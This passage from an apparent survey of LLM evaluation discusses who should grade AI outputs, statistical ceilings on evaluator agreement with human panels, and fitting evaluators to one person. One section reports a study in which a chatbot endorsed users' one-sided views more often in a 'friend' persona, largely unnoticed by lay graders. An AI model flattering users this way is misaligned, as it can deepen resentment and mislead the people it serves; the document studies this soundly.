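Non-experts also differ among themselves. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, collected comparisons of 28 models from 23,404 people in the US and UK. On average, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. One Mistral model came second among British adults under 35 and tenth among those aged 55 and over. But participants chose their own topics, so older and younger people may have judged answers to quite different questions.

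*Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026) compared five language models' scores for the cultural fit of AI-generated stories with scores from representatives of five African communities. The models' correlations with the average scores ranged from 0.82 to 0.89 for the Luo representatives, but only from 0.26 to 0.40 for the AmaXhosa representatives. Agreement within the two groups was about the same (ICC between 0.60 and 0.63 for each), so inconsistent grading among the AmaXhosa representatives is unlikely to explain the gap. An evaluator validated on one community would have needed a separate check for the other.

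Separate panels for each country would solve only part of the problem. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For each everyday request, participants chose among the same four responses, which were written to reflect different values. A bereaved person, for instance, might want religious comfort or secular advice. Preferences varied widely within every country, so a national average would describe many people poorly.

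When 21 language models in their study answered the same requests in English, nearly all of the responses leaned towards secular and self-expressive values. Even a representative panel can't reveal that some people would prefer a traditional answer if none of the responses offers one.

### Which panel has authority

A panel usually both sets the standard and checks whether an output meets it. If the aim is to meet a user's requirements, it helps to separate these two jobs, because the best people for one may be poor at the other.

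The case for using experts to grade correctness is that they catch errors other people miss. In *LongEval* (2023), graders had to detect errors that researchers had planted in summaries. On this yes-or-no task, Mechanical Turk workers were right 62% of the time, and freelancers with professional writing experience were right 90% of the time. But experts deserve extra weight only within their subject. A physician's view on whether a dose is safe should outweigh a patient's, but a physician's preference for long answers should not. The same applies to SummEval's experts, who knew a great deal about summarization but were not necessarily typical news readers.

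Intended users are better judges of usefulness, because they know what they are trying to do and what they can understand. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), ten lay people and five physicians rated AI answers to patients' questions. Lay people tended to find ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when physicians considered them more accurate and complete. This is only suggestive with so few raters, but physicians' ratings alone would not have revealed it.

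The argument against relying on users is that they can find a wrong answer useful. In *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (2026), participants found advice that experts had rated perfect no more actionable than advice with faults. Users may also judge answers by a different standard than experts do. According to *Between Knowledge and Care* (2026), a study of AI advice on diabetes, patients compare AI with having no information, while physicians compare it with adequate clinical care. A patient could then give a mediocre answer a high grade and a physician could give it a low one without either being mistaken.

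Graders who represent users also need to be users themselves. Someone paid to grade a summary of an article they would never have chosen to read may not share a subscriber's priorities. SummEval's crowd grades are therefore weak evidence of what news readers want, even if the data contain no errors.

The organisation has a claim to set policy, such as the hospital's rule about mentioning emergency services, because it is responsible for what its product does. But its interests may conflict with those of its users, for example if flattering answers keep them subscribed.

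### When the panels conflict

Emotional support is a hard case. Suppose a user writes that a friend hasn't replied for two days because the friend is selfish. One response comforts the user and agrees that the friend is selfish. Another is just as comforting but suggests that the friend may be overwhelmed. The user may well prefer the first response, a clinician may worry that it will deepen the user's resentment, and the company may have no policy on the matter.

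Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, studied this kind of conflict with GPT-5.6 responses to Reddit posts. The model agreed with the poster's interpretation more often when asked to act as a friend than when asked to act as a therapist. Two clinically trained graders and 94 lay graders judged responses from both personas and from the unprompted model. In 30 cases, both clinical graders marked a form of endorsement, such as agreeing with the poster's view of events or moral judgment of others. A majority of the lay graders noticed it in only 18 of those cases. The lay graders rated the friend and therapist responses almost equally helpful, at 2.87 and 2.78 on a scale from 0 to 4.

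The evidence is not strong enough to conclude that the clinicians should decide. Their own kappa for endorsement was only 0.40, with a confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.64. Chi and colleagues did not measure whether endorsement harmed anyone, and they note that agreeing with someone can be appropriate when that person really has been treated unfairly. The lay graders were also reading about other people's troubles, and someone in distress might judge the same response differently.

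Averaging the panels' grades would be a poor compromise. If users give a response a 4 and clinicians give it a 2, the average of 3 hides the disagreement and matches neither group's grade. Chi and colleagues recommend measuring the user's experience and the response's behaviour separately. The company then has to decide how much possible harm it will accept in exchange for comforting users, and it should put that decision in a written policy that others can challenge. It might reject responses that treat an uncertain accusation as fact, then choose among the rest according to users' preferences. That would give clinicians a veto, which is defensible when the possible harm is serious. A publisher of popular fiction would have much less reason to give trained writers a veto over what its readers enjoy.

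The conflict also changes if the user has stated a requirement. If they asked the chatbot to challenge their assumptions, the agreeable response fails by their own standard, however pleasant it is to read. The lay graders' record suggests that the user might not notice. In this case the user has the authority to set the standard, but a clinician may be better placed to check whether the response met it.

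## How grader disagreement limits an automated evaluator

A well-chosen panel still produces noisy grades, because another group of similar people would have graded some outputs differently. No evaluator can predict that noise from the output, so even a perfect one would not fully agree with the panel. The highest agreement it could be expected to reach is called the ceiling. Developers can estimate the ceiling from how much the graders disagree, and they need it to interpret an evaluator's results. A correlation of 0.6 with human scores is poor if the ceiling is 0.95 but excellent if it is 0.63.

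### The ceiling for scores

Classical test theory, which psychologists developed for exams, treats each score as the sum of a true score and an error. An output's true score is the average score that a very large number of similar graders would give it. The error is the difference between one grader's score and that average, due to factors such as slips, strictness and personal taste. A true score can still be wrong. For example, if most graders would believe a false claim in a medical answer, the answer's true score is too high.

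Suppose true scores have a variance of 1.0 across outputs and each grader's errors have a variance of 1.5. The reliability of a single grader, R, is the share of the total variance that comes from true scores, or 1.0/2.5 = 0.40. Averaging k graders divides the error variance by k if their errors are independent. This gives the Spearman–Brown formula for the reliability of a panel:

R<sub>k</sub> = kR / (1 + (k − 1)R)

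With three graders, the error variance falls to 0.5 and the panel's reliability is 1.0/1.5, or 0.67.

A perfect evaluator would give every output its true score. Its correlation with the panel's average is their covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations. Because errors are unrelated to true scores, the covariance is just the variance of the true scores:

ceiling = V<sub>true</sub> / √(V<sub>true</sub> × V<sub>panel</sub>) = √(V<sub>true</sub> / V<sub>panel</sub>) = √R<sub>k</sub>

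With R = 0.40, the ceiling rises quickly over the first few graders:

| Graders in the panel | Panel reliability | Ceiling for an evaluator | Expected correlation of one more person with the panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.59 |

The last column is √(R × R<sub>k</sub>). It is lower than the ceiling because an extra person, unlike a perfect evaluator, makes errors.

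An evaluator's expected correlation with the panel is its correlation with the true scores multiplied by the ceiling. Noise in the grades therefore lowers every evaluator's expected correlation by the same proportion, so a developer can still compare evaluators on noisy grades, given enough outputs.

For SummEval, Narayanan's reliability estimates for the three experts imply ceilings of about 0.84 for relevance and 0.98 for consistency. The largest Qwen2.5 model reached 0.59 and 0.61. Dividing by the ceilings gives 0.70 and 0.62, so grader noise explains only a small part of the shortfall for relevance and almost none for consistency. The real ceilings may be somewhat lower, because the experts saw one another's scores before revising their own. But even their first-round alpha of 0.41 would imply a ceiling of about 0.82 for the average of three experts.

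*Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (Uto, 2026) shows that quadratic-weighted kappa has nearly the same ceiling as correlation if the evaluator's scores have the same average and spread as the panel's. True scores are less spread out than a panel's scores, because errors add variance, so an evaluator that reported the true scores exactly would get a weighted kappa of about 2R<sub>k</sub>/(1 + R<sub>k</sub>). For a single grader with R = 0.40, that is 0.57. To reach the ceiling of 0.63, the evaluator would have to exaggerate the differences between outputs, which would make its scores less accurate.

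### Estimating the ceiling from uneven data

The Spearman–Brown formula assumes that every output has the same number of graders and the same amount of noise. Real datasets often have neither. Cumlin (2026), in *Rho-Perfect*, offers an estimate that allows for both kinds of unevenness:

ρ-Perfect = √((V − N) / V)

V is the variance of the outputs' average scores. N is the typical noise in those averages, calculated by dividing the variance of each output's scores by that output's number of graders, then averaging over all outputs.

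Suppose V is 0.80. Half the outputs are uncontroversial and have three graders each, whose scores have a variance of 0.3, so the noise in their average is 0.3/3, or 0.1. The other half are contested and have five graders each, whose scores have a variance of 1.5, so the noise is 1.5/5, or 0.3. N is the mean of the two noise values, 0.2, and the ceiling is √((0.8 − 0.2)/0.8), or about 0.87. Cumlin suggests using at least 50 outputs with at least three grades each.

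If the estimate is right, its square should predict the correlation between the average scores of two similar panels. Cumlin knew of no public dataset that two panels had rated, so he split the graders of four existing datasets in half at random and calculated ρ-Perfect from one half only. The squared estimate matched the correlation between the halves for one set of speech clips (0.80), films (0.73) and music (0.50). The worst match was another speech dataset, with a squared estimate of 0.26 and an actual correlation of 0.30. The film data show why unequal numbers of graders matter. Films had between 5 and 583 ratings each, and a standard ICC put the reliability at 0.90, compared with the actual correlation of 0.73.

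This test can't detect errors that graders share, because both halves of each dataset came from the same pool of people. The method assumes that graders' errors on the same output are independent. If graders do share errors, ρ-Perfect would still be a good estimate of how well an evaluator could predict these graders, but an evaluator at the ceiling would share their mistakes. If graders have talked to each other, the ceiling comes out too high, because they agree more than strangers would and the formula counts the extra agreement as evidence of true quality.

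The estimate can also be too low. Pieper and Voran (2026), in *Bounds on Agreement between Subjective and Objective Measurements*, independently derived the same ceiling for ratings of speech, images and video. They treat a grader's constant leniency as noise, which is correct if different outputs go to different graders. If the same three people grade everything, their leniency shifts every average equally and can't affect a correlation, but the formula still counts it as noise. If true scores have a variance of 1.0, leniency 0.5 and other errors 0.5, the ceiling for such a panel is 0.93, but the formula gives about 0.85. Subtracting each grader's average from their scores first would remove most of this underestimate.

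Pieper and Voran also derive a floor for the evaluator's typical error, measured as the root mean squared difference from the panel's average:

smallest expected error = √(average variance of the grades / number of graders)

Across 18 tests on five-point scales, the variance of the grades averaged 0.64. With that variance, even a perfect evaluator would typically miss the average of three graders by 0.46 points, and the average of 24 graders by 0.16.

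A ceiling belongs to a set of outputs as well as to the graders. Cumlin compared a speech-quality model's correlation with human ratings on several subsets of one dataset:

| Speech clips | Model's correlation | Estimated ceiling | Share of ceiling reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.87 | 0.95 | 92% |
| Bandpass filtered | 0.93 | 0.97 | 96% |
| Clean | 0.62 | 0.82 | 76% |
| Bursts of distortion | 0.39 | 0.70 | 56% |

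The model did badly on bursts of distortion, and noisy ratings only partly explain why. The lower ceiling for clean clips is probably due to their more uniform quality, which lowers correlations even when graders are just as careful.

### The ceiling for pass-or-fail grades

For pass-or-fail grades, the ceiling depends on how people split on each output. If a share p of graders would pass an output, an evaluator matches a randomly chosen grader with probability p by passing it and 1 − p by failing it. The best policy is to give the more popular grade, which matches with probability max(p, 1 − p). Two randomly chosen graders match if both pass the output or both fail it, which has probability p² + (1 − p)².

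| Share who would pass the output | Best evaluator matches one grader | Two graders match | Best evaluator matches a majority of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 60% | 52% | 65% |
| 80% | 80% | 68% | 90% |
| 90% | 90% | 82% | 97% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Two graders can't match each other more often than the best evaluator matches one of them. The graders' match rate, p² + (1 − p)², is a weighted average of p and 1 − p, so it can't exceed the larger of the two, which is the best evaluator's match rate.

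If 80% of graders pass an output, an evaluator that passes it on 80% of its runs will match a random grader only 68% of the time, while one that always passes it will match 80% of the time. Raw agreement therefore favours an evaluator that always gives the majority verdict over one that reflects how divided graders are.

The ceiling for a whole dataset depends on how the disagreement is spread across cases. Two HealthBench physicians gave the same grade about 78% of the time. If every case divided physicians to the same degree, the more popular grade would have 87% support on each case, and the best evaluator would match a random physician 87% of the time. But physicians would also agree 78% of the time if they were unanimous on 56% of cases and evenly split on the rest, and then the best evaluator would match a random physician only 78% of the time. The ceiling could be anywhere between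 those two figures, and about two physicians per case are too few to locate it more precisely.

### Why agreement between people is not the limit

The formulas show that an evaluator can agree with human graders more than they agree with one another, although developers often treat agreement between people as the maximum. With R = 0.40, two graders' scores correlate at 0.40, but a perfect evaluator's scores would correlate at 0.63 with either grader's and at 0.82 with the average of three graders' scores. GDPval's automated evaluator agreed with experts less than they agreed with one another, and even the experts' level of agreement was probably well below the maximum the evaluator could have reached.

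Uto calculated the ceiling for two public sets of essays, each scored by two people. ASAP contains student essays on eight topics. ELLIPSE contains essays by English learners, scored on six qualities such as grammar and cohesion. The figures are average quadratic-weighted kappas, and the automated scorers' results measure agreement with the two people's combined score.

| | ASAP | ELLIPSE |
|---|---|---|
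| One person and the other | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Scorer that makes errors as large as one person's | 0.81 | 0.58 |
| Scorer based on BERT, an older language model | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| Stronger published scorer | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| Ceiling | 0.93 | 0.82 |

A developer who took 0.50 as the limit for ELLIPSE would have stopped with the BERT scorer, which had passed it. The stronger scorer reached 0.69 and still left room for improvement. The stronger scorers' results come from slightly different test set-ups, but the differences from the human figure on ELLIPSE are too large for that to matter much. Uto notes that the real ceiling could be lower than the estimate if the two graders share a bias.

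Speech ratings offer a more direct check, because one archive has scores from about 80 trained raters for each of 140 short English conversations, most of them by learners. Uehara (2026), in *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling*, reports that two raters' fluency scores correlated at 0.39 on average. In theory, one rater should therefore correlate at √0.39, or about 0.63, with the average of a very large panel, and the measured correlation was 0.62.

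Uehara's automated scorer combined measures of pausing and speed with a language model's judgment of the transcript. Uehara did not fit any part of it to the human scores. On 130 learners' speeches, its correlation with the panel's average was 0.82, higher than that of 81% of the individual raters. The best rater reached 0.88, and the ceiling was 0.99. The median rater reached 0.73 but the mean was only 0.62, which suggests that a minority of raters agreed very poorly with everyone else and lowered the mean, making it easy to beat.

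The scorer correlated with the true scores about as well as the average of three or four typical raters would, according to the Spearman–Brown formula. This is much better than a single rater would do, but well short of the average of 80 raters.

### How noisy grades can flatter an evaluator

The claim that an evaluator agrees with people as well as they agree with each other can mislead even when the figures are correct. When two people are compared, both people's errors lower their agreement. When an evaluator is compared with a majority vote, its own errors count in full but relatively few of the panel's do, because voting removes some of them. Comparing the two figures therefore favors the evaluator, and more so as the amount of noise grows.

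Elangovan and colleagues looked for this effect in MNLI, a dataset in which five people judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Overall, Claude 3 Sonnet seemed to match people. Its alpha with the majority was 0.72, while people's alpha with one another was 0.70. Dividing the items by how much people agreed gave a different picture:

| Items | Share of dataset | Alpha among people | Alpha between evaluator and majority |
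|---|---|---|---|
| All five agreed | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Four of five agreed | 25% | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Fewer agreed | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 |

The evaluator did better than human graders on items they disagreed about and worse on items they were certain about. Its overall score averaged the two results, which hid its mistakes on items that five graders had found clear.

But the 1.00 overstates what people can do, because the first row contains only items on which all five had agreed. A sixth person would not have matched them every time. A fairer test leaves out one person at random and measures how often that person matches the other four when those four agree. In MNLI, the four agree on all the unanimous items, which make up 58% of the dataset, and on a fifth of the items with one dissenter (when the dissenter is the person left out), for a total of 63%. The person left out matches them only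 on the unanimous items, or 92% of the time. From the published figures, the evaluator would match the same four people on these items about 88% of the time.

The same calculation for SNLI, a similar dataset, gives 91% for the fifth person and 80% for the evaluator. Selection therefore explains most of the apparent gap on MNLI, but on SNLI the evaluator was much worse than a person on clear items. Elangovan and colleagues were right to recommend separate results for clear and contested items, but the way items are selected should not guarantee a perfect score for the human comparison.

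Their simulation with a random labeller illustrates the danger. Suppose two people disagree about every output in a set. Their agreement is 0%, while a coin toss would match either of them half the time, so the coin appears to do the task better than people. This extreme result requires a selected set of outputs. On a complete set of pass-or-fail grades, two independent graders drawn from the same population agree at least half the time on average, so a coin couldn't beat them. A weak evaluator can still look respectable on a dataset with many contested outputs, because the human agreement it is compared with is low.

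An evaluator's systematic fault can also be harder to detect on outputs that graders dispute. When Mistral Large scored SummEval summaries for coherence, its alpha with the human median was 0.55 on the summaries that divided the three experts most, but only 0.35 on those where all three gave the same score. People tended to be most certain about the best and worst summaries, and Mistral almost never gave a 5. Its tendency toward middling scores did little harm on summaries that people disputed or found middling.

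Medical evaluators show a similar contrast. In *MeditronFO* (Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues, 2026), the model Gemma-4-31B graded HealthBench responses and scored 0.698 on macro F1, which weights passes and fails equally. Physicians compared with one another in the same way scored 0.672. The same model also compared pairs of answers to difficult clinical cases. On the 576 pairs where every clinician had reached the same verdict, it agreed with that verdict 76.4% of the time. Many of the mismatches involved ties, but in about 69 pairs the model preferred the answer that all the clinicians had ranked lower.

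Most of those pairs had only two clinicians, and two people can agree by luck. A third clinician would have disagreed with some of the verdicts, although the published figures don't show how many. The same problem arises whenever developers use agreement within a small panel to sort outputs by certainty. For example, three graders who each toss a coin will be unanimous a quarter of the time. A developer who wants a set of clear cases needs either more graders per output or an independent check, such as a reference source that settles whether the answer was safe.

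### What it means to beat a typical grader

Several evaluators, including Uehara's speech scorer, have now predicted a panel's average better than a typical person. In *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (Wan, Lin and Kreiss, 2026), 304 people and 16 language models rated how likely someone would be to say that a woman, a man or a non-binary person has a given feature, such as a chiselled jawline. For women and non-binary people, the models' correlations with the average human rating were around or above a typical rater's. They were lower for men.

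These results support the conclusion that the evaluator may estimate the whole panel's opinion better than one person hired from the same population would. This doesn't mean that the evaluator has better judgment, because the ratings of a person with unusual tastes can correlate poorly with the panel's even if that person hasn't misread anything.

An automated evaluator can also outperform a typical grader and still have obvious faults. Ratings from the models Wan and colleagues tested clustered between 3 and 5 on a seven-point scale, with fewer 6s and 7s than people gave. This barely affects the correlation with human ratings, but a developer who acted only on model ratings of 6 or more would miss many features that people associate strongly with one gender.

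In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan*, Xu, Zeng and Zhao (2026) had four people and a vision-language model rate how well 168 AI-generated images showed their intended subjects, on a scale from 0 to 2. The model's weighted kappa with the human majority was 0.73, higher than the kappa between any two people. But its kappa with individual people averaged 0.56, barely above the average of 0.53 between pairs of people. Most of the model's apparent lead came from comparing it with the majority instead of with individuals.

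### Single grades and rankings of systems

When a filter uses a single grade to decide whether to show an answer, any error in that grade can lead to the wrong decision. Random errors matter less when a developer chooses between two models by their average scores over many outputs, because the errors largely cancel. This is how hundreds of general readers could show a clear overall preference for AI-written excerpts even though any two of them hardly agreed.

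Suppose system A's outputs are truly 0.2 points better than system B's on average. On a single request, the difference between their scores varies around that average with a standard deviation of 1.5. The first column of percentages gives the chance that A gets the higher average score. The second gives that chance if the evaluator also adds 0.3 points to every output from B, perhaps because B writes longer answers.

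| Requests graded | A wins, random errors only | A wins, with a bias towards B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 47% |
| 100 | 91% | 25% |
| 400 | 99.6% | 9% |
| 1,600 | almost 100% | 0.4% |

When grading errors are random, a few hundred requests are enough to produce a dependable ranking, even if single grades are almost useless. More data only make a wrong ranking more certain when a bias favors the worse system enough to reverse the order. A bias that raises both systems' scores equally cancels out and doesn't affect the ranking.

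A correct ranking is therefore weak evidence that the individual grades are good. Elangovan and colleagues examined 52 MT-Bench comparisons between Alpaca-13B and GPT-3.5. The human majority preferred GPT-3.5 in 79% of them and Claude 3 Sonnet preferred it in 90%, so both ranked GPT-3.5 higher, but Claude's alpha with the human majority was 0.01. A rule that always chose GPT-3.5 would also have ranked the two systems correctly.

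The image study shows both a strength and a weakness of averages. It mainly tested whether image generators benefit from writing a plan before they draw. Xu and colleagues replaced the generator's plan with other texts, producing eight conditions, and compared the average image scores. A second model scored all 3,110 images. It gave the same score as the first only 67% of the time and gave higher scores overall, but both models ranked the eight conditions in the same order.

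Two human annotators graded images for 40 new prompts under four of the conditions, and their scores did not fully confirm that order. On those prompts, the first model scored images drawn from a short reference description 0.38 points higher than images drawn from the generator's own plan, while the annotators' scores for the two kinds of image differed by only 0.03. The second model had also favoured the reference description on the full set, by about 0.23 points. Both models belong to the Qwen family, so they may share a preference that comparing them with each other would not reveal.

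The evidence for this bias is suggestive but not conclusive. The gap between the evaluator and the annotators was 2.2 standard errors, but Xu and colleagues checked four such comparisons. If there were no bias, at least one of four independent comparisons would show a gap this large about 10% of the time. As a precaution, they withdrew their claim that the reference description was better.

The researchers' first validation found no sign of bias towards any condition. But with only 21 images per condition, it could not have detected a bias smaller than about 0.45 points, and several of the effects they wanted to measure were smaller than that. The second validation was more informative because people graded the same prompts under every condition, so the researchers could calculate the differences between conditions from the human grades exactly as they had from the evaluator's. Developers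 who use an evaluator to rank systems can do the same, with a sample large enough to detect a bias as small as the difference they care about.

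## Fitting an evaluator to one person

A developer can fit the evaluator to one person, such as a novelist who wants drafts judged by their own taste, instead of trying to get a panel to agree. Differences in taste and strictness between people then no longer matter. The evaluator is still limited because the person will sometimes grade the same output differently at different times, will give only a few grades, and will have criteria they haven't put into words.

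How much an evaluator could gain from being fitted to one person depends on why people disagree. It can learn a person's stable habits, such as always preferring short answers, but not their lapses in attention. In a case study from *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026), disagreement came largely from annotators' stable individual tendencies. That is encouraging for personal evaluators, but people in other studies were much less consistent.

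### How self-consistency limits the evaluator

Suppose a person has a settled view of whether each output should pass, but slips and gives the opposite grade with probability e. If slips are independent, two grades of the same output match when the person slips neither time or both times. Self-consistency, s, is therefore

s = (1 − e)² + e²

Solving for the slip rate gives

e = (1 − √(2s − 1)) / 2

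For a person who repeats 82% of their grades, √0.64 = 0.8, so e, the chance that a grade departs from their settled view, is 0.10. An evaluator that knew this person's settled view of every output would match only 90% of their grades, because nothing in an output shows when the person will slip.

The 90% is a best case because it assumes slips are equally likely on every output. As with a panel, the ceiling is lower if the inconsistency is concentrated on a few outputs. A person who was firm about 64% of outputs and tossed a coin for the rest would also repeat 82% of their grades, but no evaluator could match more than 82% of them on average.

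Slips also make a good evaluator look worse than it is. With a slip rate of 10%, an evaluator that is right about the person's settled view 95% of the time would match 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 86% of their grades. One remedy is to have the person grade each test output three times and use the majority. At the same slip rate, the majority would be wrong 2.8% of the time, so a perfect evaluator would match 97% of the grades instead of 90%. This triples the grading work, and it fails if the person remembers the earlier grades.

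The model fails when a person's criteria change. If someone never slips but becomes stricter between two sessions and changes 18% of their grades, their self-consistency is again 82%. An evaluator that applied the new standard could match every new grade, while one that applied the old standard would match 82% of them, so the 90% ceiling is wrong for both. Collecting more repeat grades wouldn't help, because a majority of three would mix the two standards.

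### How often people repeat their own grades

Researchers rarely measure self-consistency. *Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2023) searched an archive of more than 80,000 language-processing papers and found only 56 relevant ones that reported it.

The most relevant figures for chatbots come from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, in which ten people repeated comparisons after three days and favoured the same response 68.0% of the time. They repeated 73.9% of the choices they had first marked as "much better" and 58.6% of those marked "slightly better". Under the slip formula, these rates imply ceilings of about 80% overall, 85% for strong preferences and 71% for slight ones. The formula fits only roughly, because participants could also call the responses about the same, and doing so the second time counted as a change. With only 46 strong preferences, the 95% interval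 for their repeat rate runs from about 60% to 84%, so their ceiling could be anywhere from 72% to 91%.

Abercrombie and colleagues had 16 crowdworkers label short texts twice, two weeks apart. For each task, the researchers had picked 50 texts that earlier annotators had disagreed on. The texts were not AI outputs.

| Question about the text | Two people agree | Same person agrees after two weeks |
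|---|---|---|
| Is it offensive? | 68.3% | 74.4% |
| Is its sentiment positive, negative or objective? | 63.6% | 69.2% |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 58.6% | 72.6% |
| Does a phrase refer to something? | 76.2% | 80.5% |
| All four tasks | 66.7% | 74.2% |

Workers disagreed with one another 33.3% of the time and with themselves 25.8% of the time, so fitting an evaluator to one worker would have removed less than a quarter of the disagreement. Individual workers agreed with themselves between 67.5% and 81.5% of the time, so choosing an unusually consistent one would have helped only a little.

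The same study sorted texts by whether people agreed with one another and with themselves. A personal evaluator should help most where people disagree with one another but are consistent with themselves, and only 14.5% of the texts fell into that group. On another 36.5%, people disagreed both with one another and with themselves. These shares would probably differ in an ordinary sample, since every text was chosen because it was contested. Abercrombie and colleagues acknowledge that some of the crowdworkers may also have been inattentive.

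Two small medical studies had specialists regrade chatbot answers. In one, *Exploring LLM-based chatbot effectiveness in answering questions* (Smyth and Tsichlaki, 2026), an orthodontist regraded 20 answers about jaw surgery after four weeks. The kappas between the orthodontist's first and second scores were 0.69 for accuracy, 0.80 for reliability of the information and 0.75 for overall quality. The kappas between the orthodontist and a second researcher, on all 60 answers, were similar, at 0.81, 0.74 and 0.73.

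In the other study, *Evaluating DeepResearch and DeepThink in anterior cruciate ligament surgery patient education* (Gültekin, Inoue and colleagues, 2025), two surgeons regraded answers about knee surgery after a week. Their ICCs with their own earlier scores were 0.62 and 0.67, while their ICC with each other was 0.80. It would be strange if surgeons really agreed with a colleague more than with themselves, and the difference may be due to chance, because there were 20 answers and most scored near the top of a four-point scale. The paper also reports an ICC of 0.85 for consistency, even though every answer's average score for consistency was the maximum, which leaves an ICC undefined.

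People grading students' work can be more consistent with themselves. In *Developing Consistency Among Undergraduate Graders Scoring Open-Ended Statistics Tasks* (2024), an instructor rescored the same answers about ten weeks later, and the two sets of scores agreed with a quadratic-weighted kappa of 0.82. The four undergraduate graders were less consistent, and the lowest kappa among them had a 95% interval of 0.46 to 0.68. Experience may explain the difference, but one instructor is too few to show that.

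Abercrombie and colleagues cite two studies in which people became less consistent as the time between gradings grew. Slips alone wouldn't produce that pattern, so either people remembered and repeated their grades after short intervals, or their standards changed over time. A developer should leave enough time for the person to forget their earlier grades, and should treat a consistency figure from a single session as optimistic.

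Having someone grade the same outputs twice is still the fairest way to check how carefully they grade. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) proposes using an annotator's second label on the same pair to assess the first. Unlike comparing their labels with other people's, this doesn't penalise unusual taste.

### What sixteen grades can show

People soon tire of grading, so there are usually few examples for fitting and testing a personal evaluator. Suppose the evaluator matches 14 of a person's 16 test grades, or 87.5%. The 95% interval for its true match rate runs from about 64% to 97%, so it could be getting more than a third of grades wrong or almost none.

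| Grades matched | Match rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 14 of 16 | 87.5% | 64–97% |
| 56 of 64 | 87.5% | 77–94% |
| 350 of 400 | 87.5% | 84–90% |

The uncertainty is greater for rare faults. If five of the 16 outputs are bad and the evaluator catches four of them, the interval for the share of bad outputs it would catch in general runs from about 38% to 96%.

Using the same grades to choose an evaluator and to test it biases its score upward. If ten candidate evaluators would each match 75% of the person's grades in the long run, each has about a 20% chance of matching at least 14 of 16. If their errors are independent, there is an 89% chance that at least one of the ten reaches that score. If a developer picked the best one and reported its score, the excess over 75% would be luck. Real candidates tend to make the same errors, which reduces the bias, but it is still safer to keep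 some grades back for a final test.

Showing that a personal evaluator beats a shared one is harder still. Suppose the two give different grades on 20% of outputs, with the personal evaluator right on 13% and the shared one right on 7%. An 80% chance of detecting that six-point advantage would require about 430 grades from the same person. Few people will provide that many, so in practice developers can verify the advantage only on average across many users.

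### EvalGen's offline test

Shankar and colleagues also tested EvalGen, their tool for building automated checks, offline on two sets of GPT-3.5-Turbo outputs. One had 84 summaries of medical conversations, which were supposed to leave out personal details, and the other had 100 product descriptions written from product details and customer reviews. Two of the researchers graded every output, then gave EvalGen 16 grades from each set and compared the checks it chose with all the grades.

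The study used three measures. Coverage is the share of bad outputs that at least one check fails, and the false-failure rate is the share of good outputs that at least one check fails. Alignment combines them as a harmonic mean:

alignment = 2 × coverage × (1 − false-failure rate) / (coverage + 1 − false-failure rate)

| | Medical summaries | Product descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Bad outputs | 27 of 84 | 49 of 100 |
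| Coverage | 33% | 73% |
| False-failure rate | 10% | 39% |
| Alignment | 48% | 66% |

For the medical summaries, the checks caught nine of the 27 bad outputs and wrongly failed about six of the 57 good ones. They matched the researchers' grades on about 71% of the summaries, but passing every summary would have matched 68%. For the product descriptions, the checks caught roughly 36 of the 49 bad outputs, wrongly failed 20 of the 51 good ones, and matched about 67% of the grades.

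The two false-failure rates partly reflect limits that the researchers set in advance. They wanted at most 10% for both tasks but raised the limit to 40% for the product descriptions because SPADE, the fully automatic system they were comparing with EvalGen, couldn't meet 10%. SPADE had all the grades, but at the same false-failure rates its coverage was the same as EvalGen's on the medical summaries and lower, at 49%, on the product descriptions. The researchers chose EvalGen's criteria themselves, which may have helped more than extra grades, although the two systems also selected their checks differently.

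The choice of which 16 outputs the person grades can also matter. When Shankar and colleagues drew them at random ten times, alignment varied widely. EvalGen instead uses its checks to alternate between outputs that are probably bad and outputs that are probably good, so that the person sees some of each.

This test is only indirect evidence about personal fit, because the grades came from two researchers rather than one user. In the user study, the nine practitioners rated how much they agreed that the checks aligned with their own grades. Their ratings ranged from 1 to 6 on a seven-point scale, with a median of 4.

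### When the written criterion is incomplete

More grades can't always make up for a missing criterion. All the participants in the user study had a criterion against extracting hashtags from tweets. One took this to mean that if a tweet said "#Nike", the output shouldn't list Nike at all. Another wanted Nike listed, but without the hashtag symbol. EvalGen gave both the same check, which looked for the symbol in the output and fitted the second participant's grades but not the first's.

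The first participant would fail an output that lists "Nike", the second would pass it, and the check passes it. Failing more such outputs wouldn't get the first participant a better check, because EvalGen used grades only to choose among the candidates it had generated, and every candidate was based on the same reading of the criterion. Adding one sentence, saying that names appearing only as hashtags don't count, could have led EvalGen to generate the right candidate.

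That participant worked out the stricter rule only after grading several outputs, so asking for complete criteria at the start wouldn't have solved the problem. A tool could instead ask why the person rejected an output that passed all its checks. Several participants wanted EvalGen to use written comments on their thumbs-down grades in this way.

### What personalised evaluators know about the person

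Early work relied on descriptions of people. *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?* (2024) gave a language model a profile, such as demographic details or a free-form description, and asked it to predict which response that person would prefer and to state how certain it was. A profile is easy to supply but leaves out a lot. For example, two novelists of the same age and nationality may want opposite things from an editor.

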